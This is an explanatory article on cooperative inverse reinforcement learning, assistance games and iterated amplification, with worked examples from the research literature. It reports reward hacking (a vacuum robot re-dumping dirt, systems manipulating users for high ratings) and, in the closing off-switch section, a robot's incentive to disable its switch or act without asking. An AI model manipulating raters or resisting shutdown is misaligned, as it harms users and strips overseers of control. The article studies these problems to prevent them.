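# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Iterated Amplification: two alignment proposals and how they differ

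## The two problems these proposals address

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and iterated amplification are two proposals for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people they serve want them to. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published CIRL in 2016. Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification in blog posts from the mid-2010s onwards and tested it with two colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. CIRL addresses people's inability to write down exactly what they want, while iterated amplification addresses the problem that some tasks are too large for any one person to carry out or even judge.

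### Objectives that nobody can write down in full

Designers often use a *reward function* to tell an AI system what to achieve. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action according to how good it is. For example, a vacuum-cleaning robot might get one point each time it picks up a patch of dirt. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "if there is dirt underneath, switch on the suction; otherwise move forward". *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is a family of methods for finding, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The robot tries many ways of moving around the room and settles on the ones that earn the most points.

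*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a vacuum robot from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's well-known AI textbook to show how a reasonable-looking objective can go wrong. If the robot earns points for picking up dirt, its best policy is to pick up some dirt, dump it on the floor and pick it up again, indefinitely. The paper's other example is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. A designer can patch the robot's reward, for instance by rewarding a clean floor instead of the act of cleaning, but the new objective may have gaps of its own.

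Better engineering does not remove this kind of failure. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes it from the ordinary kind, in which a system performs worse than its makers promised. A driver-assistance system that overlooks an obstacle needs better computer vision, whereas a recommendation system that maximises clicks, and so promotes addictive or extremist material, is already good at what its designers told it to do. Hadfield-Menell expects such errors to do more harm as systems become more capable, because people will use them where more is at stake and the systems will be better at exploiting any gap between the written objective and the intended one.

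### Tasks that nobody can judge

The second difficulty concerns the *training signal*, the information that tells a learning system how well it is doing. In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward. In *supervised learning* it is a set of examples with the right answers attached, such as photographs with the labels "cat" and "dog", from which a model learns to label new photographs. Either way the signal has to come from somewhere. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by what can supply it:

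| | A program can supply the signal | A person can supply the signal | Neither can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

A few lines of code can determine who won a game of Go. No such code exists for judging how well a car is driven, but a passenger can judge it. The tasks in the last column are what Christiano and colleagues call "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor follow enough of what an AI system is doing to judge whether it is doing them well. Their other examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. The effects of an economic policy do eventually show up in growth over several years, but a system that has to wait years for each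 piece of feedback learns very slowly.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard part of training chat assistants since the early 2020s, belongs in the middle column. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and reinforcement learning then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. For example, a rater might read two answers to the same cooking question and mark the clearer one. After many thousands of these comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. Designers therefore don't have to write a reward function by hand, but training optimizes the model for the learned score as though it were the true objective, and CIRL changes that part. RLHF also relies on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one, and iterated amplification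 is meant for cases where they can't.

The two problems are connected because when a task is too large for people to judge the outcome they care about, they tend to measure something related instead, which gives the system a misstated objective like the vacuum robot's. Christiano and colleagues give the example of designers who want a system to benefit society in the long run, which is very hard to measure, and train it on user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure. A system that maximises these ratings strongly enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

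### Inferring what someone wants

If people cannot write their objectives down, a machine might work them out from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring what reward someone is pursuing from how they act. For example, a household robot sees its owner pour coffee five mornings in a row, with tea on the same shelf, and concludes that the owner prefers coffee. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms and described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is usually large, and it includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal. An IRL method therefore needs some further reason to choose one reward function over another.

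It also needs to allow for mistakes, since people do not always take the option they like best. A common assumption is that they are *noisily rational*, also known as *Boltzmann* choice: they pick better options more often than worse ones, but not every time. In symbols, the probability that a person takes action *a* in situation *s* is

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ is the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that determines what the person wants. Q is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action and then acting well, and β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Suppose β is 1, a coffee lover gets 2 points from coffee and 1 from tea, and a tea lover gets the reverse. The coffee lover then chooses coffee with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, and tea with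 probability about 27%.

This lets the robot learn by *Bayesian belief update*. It assigns a probability to each hypothesis, multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made what it just saw, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the robot starts with even odds on "coffee lover" and "tea lover", seeing the owner choose coffee once raises the probability of "coffee lover" to 73%, and a second coffee raises it to 88%. A cup of tea on the third morning lowers it to 73% again. With a higher β, each cup would shift the probabilities further, because the robot would attribute less of the owner's behaviour to chance.

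The robot must also act before it is certain. A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a decision problem over time in which the agent cannot see the full state and acts on its beliefs about it. The robot can see the kitchen but not the owner's taste, and it must still choose between the kettle and the coffee machine. A classic result, which Hadfield-Menell reviews, is that the best policy depends only on the current belief and not on the history behind it, so the robot can forget the individual mornings and keep only the 73%. Finding that policy still takes far more computation than solving a problem in which everything is visible, and researchers mostly rely on approximations for all but small problems.

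*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) combines these ideas in a model of a helpful assistant. Fern and colleagues published a first version in 2007, intended for uses ranging from organising office work to helping people with dementia. In the model, a person picks a goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees everything the person does but not the goal, and the two take turns acting until they reach it. Both receive the same reward. To learn a new user's habits quickly, the assistant starts by assuming the user is close to rational and corrects this assumption as it watches. The resulting assistants substantially reduced users' work in two game-like environments with human subjects and in a desktop tool that offered shortcuts to folders.

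### From watching to cooperating

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell says he was starting the second year of his doctorate at Berkeley when an adviser returned from a year's sabbatical and suggested that they switch entirely to alignment. The group began by trying to state the problem formally, and this led to CIRL. His co-authors were Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

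Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using plain IRL for alignment. The first is that a robot which adopts the reward it infers will want for itself what the person wants. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that studies someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that the person gets coffee. The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person behaves as they would if no robot were there. Someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot silently watches is a poor teacher. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Fern and colleagues' model also leaves out this kind of teaching, because it treats the person's behaviour as a fixed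 part of the environment. CIRL makes the person a second player, who shares the robot's reward and therefore has a reason to teach.

The 2016 model is deliberately simple, with one human whose preferences never change and a world that both players can see in full. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that he chose it as a related problem on which researchers could make technical progress, not as an accurate picture of the world. He has since come to treat CIRL as the base case of a wider class, *assistance games*, in which the human and robot share one reward and only the human knows at the start what it depends on. "Assistance game" is now the usual term. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)*, for instance, studies an assistance game in which a robot helps a person build with blocks and must work out which of two shapes the person has in mind.

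Russell gave the idea a wider audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), where he condensed it into three principles. He restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine does not know for certain what those preferences are.
3. What people do is the ultimate evidence about what they prefer.

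The second principle, that the machine is uncertain about the objective, departs from what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people fix the objective and the machine does the rest. This uncertainty matters when the machine can learn more about the objective. Russell accepts that if no further evidence can ever arrive, the machine can simply average over the possible objectives and pursue the average. A drinks robot with even odds on coffee and tea would expect 1.5 points from either and could serve whichever it liked. But if it can watch the owner choose tomorrow, it has a reason to wait, which a fixed average of 1.5 points for each drink does not account for.

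### Building a training signal from small pieces

Christiano's idea closely resembles AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search procedure uses the network repeatedly to look ahead and find a better move than the network would choose alone. The network then trains on the moves that the search found. This second step is a case of *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce in a single pass what a slower, larger system does. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Christiano linked this procedure to his own scheme in an October 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, and pointed out that researchers could test candidate solutions by building them directly into such a program.

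Unlike Go, the tasks Christiano had in mind have no rules that settle the outcome, and in his scheme a person takes the place of the search procedure. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper with Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, the person must be capable of *decomposition*, which means splitting a question into subquestions whose answers help to answer it. A person can't oversee every detail of a large network's security, but can divide "defend these servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. The person must also be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI described the work as at a very early stage. The first experiments used five toy problems, with a short program in place of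 the human.

### The two proposals in outline

CIRL aims to build a robot that helps a person without anyone having to write down the person's goal. The human knows the goal and acts on it, sometimes by working on the task directly and sometimes by taking actions mainly to show the robot what the goal is. The robot starts with a range of possible goals, updates its belief about them after each human action, and chooses the action it expects to be best for the human. A solution to this game is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot. Under its policy, the robot bases its help on what the human has done so far, and that help can change as long as the human keeps giving evidence.

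Iterated amplification aims to provide a training signal for tasks that no person could judge alone. A human breaks a question into subquestions, gives these to several copies of the current model, X, and combines their answers into one. The human and the copies together form a system written Amplify(X). Through distillation, X then learns to give Amplify(X)'s answer in one pass, and the human works with copies of the improved X on harder questions. The final model answers without a human or subquestions. If all goes well, its answers approximate those that an exponentially large team of copies of the human would have reached. Nobody writes a reward function; what counts as a good answer depends on how the human splits the questions and combines the answers.

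## A robot learns which office supplies to make

A person needs paperclips and staples, and has a robot that can make both. The robot does not know which the person values more, and can find out only by watching the person make a few. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example in the 2016 paper that introduced CIRL. It can be solved by hand, and in the solution the person sometimes makes items they want slightly less because the robot learns more from that choice.

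### The game, item by item

The formal definition of a CIRL game has eight parts:

| Part | What it is | In the office game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states the world can be in | How many paperclips and staples the person owns, and the round number |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Two staples, one of each, or two paperclips |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips |
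| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the pile, with no element of chance |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | Every number from 0 (only staples matter) to 1 (only paperclips matter) |
| R | The shared reward, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The prior, or the probability of each starting state and each θ | Every θ is equally likely |
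| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 1, so later items count in full |

The game begins with a world state and a value of θ drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. In each round, the players see the current state, act, and see each other's action. Both then receive the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. The robot's policy can use the history of states and actions but not the rewards, so the robot can't infer θ from the rewards. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, where a reward *t* rounds ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.9, a reward two rounds ahead counts for 81% of its value.

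Nothing in this list mentions teaching or learning. Both follow from the shared reward, since a better-informed robot earns more of it.

### What the robot has to remember

Problems with two cooperating agents are usually very hard to solve. If each agent sees things the other does not, each has to allow for everything the other might have seen, and the possibilities multiply with every round. The general form of this problem is a decentralised POMDP. The time general algorithms need to solve it grows doubly exponentially, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

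The only private information in a CIRL game is θ, which never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can reduce the game to a single-agent problem. In this version, a coordinator sees everything that both players can see but does not know θ. Before each round, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make two staples if θ is below 0.4, two paperclips if it is above 0.6, and one of each otherwise". The human applies the rule to their own θ and acts. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state is the world state together with θ. With 100 world states and 5 possible values of θ, it has 500 states. If the players also made private observations, the hidden state would have to include each player's observations so far.

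As in any POMDP, the history behind the belief doesn't matter, so there is a best pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The human also needs to know this belief to choose a useful lesson. In the model this is easy because both players have watched the same moves, but real teachers can lose track of what the learner believes. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026), 101 people took turns with a simulated second teacher, and the learner ended up closer to the true reward when it told them what it had already understood.

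The reduction has two drawbacks. It assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies before the human sees θ. It also makes the coordinator choose among a very large number of rules, each assigning a human action to every possible θ. There are |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| such rules, and the coordinator can pair each with any robot action. In a cooking game where each player can add one of three ingredients or do nothing, and the human might want any of five recipes, the coordinator has 4⁵ × 4 = 4,096 choices per round.

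*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to plan without searching over the rules. A Bellman update is the basic step of planning backwards from the end of a game. It calculates how good a plan is now from how good its continuations are. At each step the planner already has the robot's response to every human action. Since the human knows θ, the planner can calculate which action a person with that θ would take instead of trying every rule. This reduces the 4,096 choices to the robot's own 4. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. The standard method ran out of memory at four recipes, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds. The new method also lets the planner assume that the person is noisily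 rational instead of perfectly rational.

Larger games, such as building houses in Minecraft, still need approximate methods, and there is a limit to what any fast method can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved that even when each player moves only once, finding a plan guaranteed to earn more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a very widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Their proof uses games in which the human's moves serve only as signals. If the human has ten signals, the players must pick ten robot actions, one for each signal, that together satisfy as many preferences as possible. This is as hard as choosing ten sites for fire stations to reach as many homes as possible. For games that repeat many times, they give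 efficient methods that reach the 63% share in the long run.

### Two staples or one of each

In the office game, the human moves once, then the robot moves once. If θ is 0.49, a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.

The robot's response depends on what it thinks the human is doing. Suppose it assumes, as standard IRL does, that the human makes whatever is immediately worth most. Such a person makes two staples whenever θ is below ½, two paperclips whenever it is above ½, and one of each only at exactly ½. When the robot sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼. It gets no more evidence before its only move, so it does what is best for that average. It makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × ¾ = 67.5 in expectation, compared with 50 for making 50 of each.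 When it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each.

A person with θ at 0.49 can therefore choose between these outcomes:

| The human makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

By giving up 0.02 on their own move, the human gains 4.1 on the robot's.

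The same comparison shows when the sacrifice is worth making. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92(1 − θ) in total. One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51, whatever θ is. The totals are equal at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, which is the lower threshold. By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. The human should make one of each when θ is between these values, whereas someone who ignored the robot would do so only at θ = ½.

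The robot has no reason to change its responses once the human adopts this rule. If the human makes two staples, θ is between 0 and 41/92, with an average of about 0.22, so making 90 staples is still the robot's best response. If the human makes one of each, θ is around ½, so the even split is still best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this pair of policies is the optimal equilibrium of the game.

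A robot that could see θ would switch from 90 staples to the even split at θ = 4/9, or about 0.444, where 90(1 − θ) equals 50. The human's threshold of 0.446 is almost the same, with a tiny adjustment because the items the human makes also have value. The human therefore makes one of each when they want the robot to make equal numbers. The robot learns nearly everything it needs for its decision, even though it never learns θ exactly.

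Averaged over all values of θ, the expected total rises only from 69 to about 69.3, because only people who are nearly indifferent change what they do. But the example proves that expert performance is not always the best demonstration, even for a robot that expects expert performance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to break the assumption that standard IRL makes about them.

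### Demonstrations on a grid

The office game has only three possible demonstrations, so it is easy to compare them all. For larger problems, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote an approximate method and tested it on simulated navigation. In the first half of each game, the human steers a robot around a grid. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and steers itself. The reward on each square is a weighted sum of several *features*, and θ is the list of weights. Each feature is a smooth bump centred on a place that both players know, and it raises the reward around that place if its weight is positive or lowers it if the weight is negative.

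An expert demonstration goes straight to the highest hill and stays there. The robot learns where the best place is but little about the rest of the map, which matters when it later starts from somewhere else. The approximate method instead picks the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total amount of each feature that the path collects, so the first term is the reward earned during the demonstration. φ_θ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The second term penalises paths whose totals differ from this expectation, and η sets how much reward the human will give up for a clearer lesson. The method suits a robot that infers θ by matching feature totals, as the simulated robot did. In one example with two areas of high reward, the instructive path visits both.

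The researchers drew 500 random values of θ and tested each with an expert demonstration and an instructive one, on maps with 3 features and maps with 10. Their main measure was *regret*, the reward lost because the robot acts on its estimate of θ instead of the true value. They also measured how far the inferred rewards and the resulting behaviour were from the true ones. Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure for both kinds of map. On the other two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features, probably because fewer weights are easier to teach.

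The result also depended on how rational the robot expected the human to be. Regret was lowest when the robot expected good but imperfect choices. A small detour is then unlikely but possible, and its probability depends on θ, so the robot can learn from it. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path, because every θ explains it equally well. Expecting perfect behaviour also limits what the robot can learn, because many values of θ share the same best path and the human can't show which of them is right.

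### Whether people teach in this way

The human in the grid experiment was a program, but *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026), a study first presented in 2016, tested whether real people change their behaviour when someone is learning from them. In one experiment, about 60 online participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or took away two points, which makes eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied. All of them earned points for their own route, and half also earned whatever points another person would later win after watching them.

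Participants in the first group took efficient routes. The teachers walked over several safe colours when plain white tiles would have done, and sometimes looped back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the first group. Both groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' routes than from the first group's.

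The algorithm improved even though it didn't account for the person's teaching, and a robot that does might learn more. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) calls a person *pedagogic* if they choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and a robot *pragmatic* if it takes this into account when interpreting those actions. A *literal* robot assumes that the person acts as they would if no robot were learning from them. People interpret language pragmatically. A listener who hears "some of the guests have left" concludes that others are still there, because a helpful speaker would otherwise have said "all".

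The best lesson depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on which lesson the person would choose. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for a fixed point, a pair of policies in which each fits the other. In their example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. When the person waits for a turn, a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach and switches to soup, while a literal robot carries on with the salad.

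In simulations with four recipes, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic human made the right dish 97% of the time when the human was fairly reliable (β = 5), compared with 46% for standard IRL. When the human was very erratic (β = 1), the figures fell to 29% and 24%, because the robot had little to interpret in the human's behaviour.

A game can have several fixed points. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The buttons would work equally well with their meanings swapped, as long as both players knew this. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, in which the colors match, but the mathematics doesn't favor it.

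### Cooking with a student and an observer

The simulated humans in those tests behaved as the robot expected. Malik and colleagues also tried mismatched pairs, in a cooking game with three ingredients and four recipes. The table shows how often each pair made the right dish:

| | Robot expects a perfect teacher | Robot expects an erratic teacher | Robot expects a perfect non-teacher | Robot expects an erratic non-teacher |
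|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaches perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Human teaches erratically | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Human acts perfectly but does not teach | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Human acts erratically and does not teach | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Differences between rows are much larger than most differences between columns, which means that what the human did mattered more than what the robot expected. A robot that expected no teaching could still succeed every time with a good teacher. The erratic human who did not teach got the most help from the robot that expected erratic behavior and no teaching.

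Malik and colleagues then ran a study with 12 people aged 18 to 25, ten of them men and ten with technical backgrounds. Each person cooked on a screen with two virtual robots, one using the CIRL solution and one using standard IRL. The researchers introduced the CIRL robot as a "student" that expected teaching and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. There were three ingredients and only two rounds, so nobody could finish a dish alone. The robot moved first in each round, and the person saw its move before choosing their own. Each participant cooked four times with each robot, with two possible recipes the first time, then three, four and five.

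Across all the tasks, the CIRL robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). With two, three or four recipes the robots did about equally well, but with five the CIRL robot was significantly better. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with. Many said they had behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". This fits the idea that people teach without being asked to. But the evidence is weak, because the advantage in success comes from the five-recipe task, which each person tried once with each robot, and because the word "student" encouraged participants to teach. The researchers call the study very preliminary.

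### When the robot can't tell whether someone is teaching

Outside the laboratory, nobody labels the robots, and a robot often won't know whether a person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) ask whether it is more harmful for a robot to wrongly assume that a person is teaching or to wrongly assume that they aren't. They argue that the robot should interpret people's actions literally, as if they weren't meant to teach.

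In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot then sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot that started with even odds now thinks there is a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot is certain that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. If the person was in fact just going somewhere, the pragmatic robot is wrong to be certain.

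Milli and Dragan prove that the same pattern holds in every game where human and robot share a payoff. They rank the four possible pairs from best to worst:

1. a pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot
2. a pedagogic human with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a pragmatic robot

The proof compares each pair with the next. Pair 1 does at least as well as pair 2 because the pragmatic robot is, by definition, the best partner for a pedagogic human. Pair 2 does at least as well as pair 3 because the pedagogic human chooses actions that improve on literal ones when the robot is literal. Pair 3 does at least as well as pair 4 because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. A literal robot that has misjudged a pedagogic human (pair 2) therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot that has misjudged a literal one (pair 4).

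They then tested both robots on the coloured-tile routes from Ho and colleagues' experiment, where the robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions applied. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot did badly with people who were not teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with people who were teaching, though that difference was not significant.

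One reason is that people told to teach do not all do so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. It was the better fit for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop does not fully explain the result, because the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in the simulation. Real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways, which the researchers could not identify.

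Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not help either. A model that mixed teaching and non-teaching behaviour predicted the participants' moves much better, but the robot that used it was no better at guessing the rewards. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how a less accurate model can lead to better guesses. Suppose there are two kinds of people, the second twice as common as the first, and both make a certain ambiguous move a third of the time. The robot wrongly assumes that the two kinds are equally common. If its model of how often each kind makes the move is exactly right, it learns nothing from seeing the move. If it wrongly thinks the second kind makes the move twice as often as the first, it will guess "second kind" and be right two times out of three, because its error about the move happens to make up for its error about how common each kind is.

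Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into robots that are easy for people to teach, which may mean simpler robots.

### The case for expecting a teacher

Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac (a co-author of the 2017 cooking paper) reply to this argument in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They accept that a pragmatic robot depends more on its model of the person, but argue that it also gives the person more control. Their example is the block-building game from the previous section. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants either a squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

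Suppose the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wants the squat shape has to do this. Someone who wants the tall shape could place either block first, so a literal robot expects them to start at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the squat shape is *b*, its new belief is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the same calculation as the literal robot's in the grass example, where a prior of ½ rose to ⅔. The caution that protected the robot from a hasty conclusion there can prevent the person from getting what they want here. If *b* is below ⅓, the new belief is still below ½. With *b* at 0.3, for instance, it rises only to about 0.46, and expecting the person to be more rational does not raise this limit. The robot still thinks the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape, when the person wanted the squat one. Starting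 on top doesn't help the person either, because the robot then puts its block at the side and again completes the tall shape.

Lazarski and Fisac call the literal robot incorrigible in this situation. A *corrigible* system is disposed to let its human overseers correct it and shut it down, but this robot can't take a correction about which shape to build.

A pragmatic robot can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the squat shape. It reasons that a person who wanted the tall shape would start on top, because a literal partner would be sure to understand that move but might misunderstand a block at the side. If the person is close to perfectly rational, the robot becomes almost certain after one move, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fisac prove that in games like this one, a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies, and that a robot can calculate these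 policies quickly.

The proof covers games in which every goal has its own clear signal and sending that signal doesn't reduce the reward. The office game does not qualify, because the human at θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 of reward to teach the robot, and three demonstrations can't distinguish every θ. The proof also assumes that the teacher imagines a literal partner who sometimes makes mistakes. When *b* is below ⅓, making this imagined partner more reliable shrinks the advantage of the clear signal, so the person has to choose more precisely for the robot to interpret it. All the tests used models of humans, so they do not show whether real people would learn the convention.

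The block game can also be used to compare the two arguments directly. Suppose that the robot's prior is accurate, so that a share *b* of people really do want the squat shape, and that nobody makes mistakes. The proportion of people who get the shape they want is then:

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches, pragmatic robot | 100% | 100% |
| Person teaches, literal robot | 70% | 90% |
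| Person does not teach, literal robot | 70% | 90% |
| Person does not teach, pragmatic robot | 65% | 55% |

The order matches Milli and Dragan's ranking, but which robot is better overall depends on how many people teach. At *b* = 0.3, the pragmatic robot gets more people the right shape if more than about 14% of them teach. At *b* = 0.1, more than about 78% must teach, which is above the 70% of instructed teachers who fitted the pedagogic model in the tile experiment. A pragmatic robot is riskier when it already has a good idea of what most people want.

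Lazarski and Fisac care less about this average than about what a person can do when the robot is wrong. If a pragmatic robot makes the squat shape for someone who wants the tall one, that person can start on top next time. But someone who wants the squat shape from a literal robot with a low prior has no first move that will work.

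## A robot decides whether to let itself be switched off

A robot that stops people from switching it off would be far more dangerous than the literal robot in the block game, which could not take a correction about which shape to build. If a robot's fixed goal is to fetch coffee, it can't succeed while it is off, so disabling the switch improves its chances, even if it has no survival instinct. The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed goal. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found that a robot that is uncertain about its goal, as in CIRL, has a reason to leave the switch alone, provided the human is good enough at deciding when to use it.

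### Act, stop or ask

The off-switch game is a very small CIRL game. The robot is considering one action, which is worth an amount U to the human. U may be negative. The human knows U, while the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the human (for instance by disabling the switch)
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- tell the human what it plans to do, and wait

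If the robot waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. There is a 90% chance that the papers are rubbish, in which case throwing them out frees up space and is worth +10. There is a 10% chance that the owner needs them, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. A rational owner approves the plan in the first case and stops the robot in the second.

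| The robot's choice | Papers are rubbish (90%) | Owner needs them (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws them out at once | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks and waits | +10 | 0 | 9 |

Asking is worth 2 more than acting, because it removes a 10% chance of losing 20. In general, the robot's incentive to wait for a rational human is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

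The first term is the value of asking the human, who allows only actions worth at least 0. The second is the value of the robot's best choice on its own. Asking improves on that choice only by stopping a bad action the robot would have taken or allowing a good one it would have passed up. Δ therefore equals the smaller of the expected loss from bad actions (here 0.1 × 20 = 2) and the expected gain from good ones (0.9 × 10 = 9). Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. This gives the main theorem of the off-switch game, that the robot never loses by asking a rational human and does strictly better by asking when it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

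Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a good decision-maker worse off on average. Without information, the robot has to make the same choice whether or not the papers matter. The robot learns from the owner's verdict whether U is positive or negative, so it can get the better outcome in each case.

This works only if the verdict depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off 10% of the time, regardless of what was in the box, exposing itself to the lightning would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to protect itself. An earlier model by Nate Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a robot's goal so that it would accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. At best, this produced a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas the robot in the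 off-switch game prefers to leave the decision to the human.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whatever is in the box. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 7.9 and the robot still asks. The advantage of waiting disappears at *e* = 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, the robot throws the papers out without asking. People would sometimes want a robot to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not let the child switch it off.

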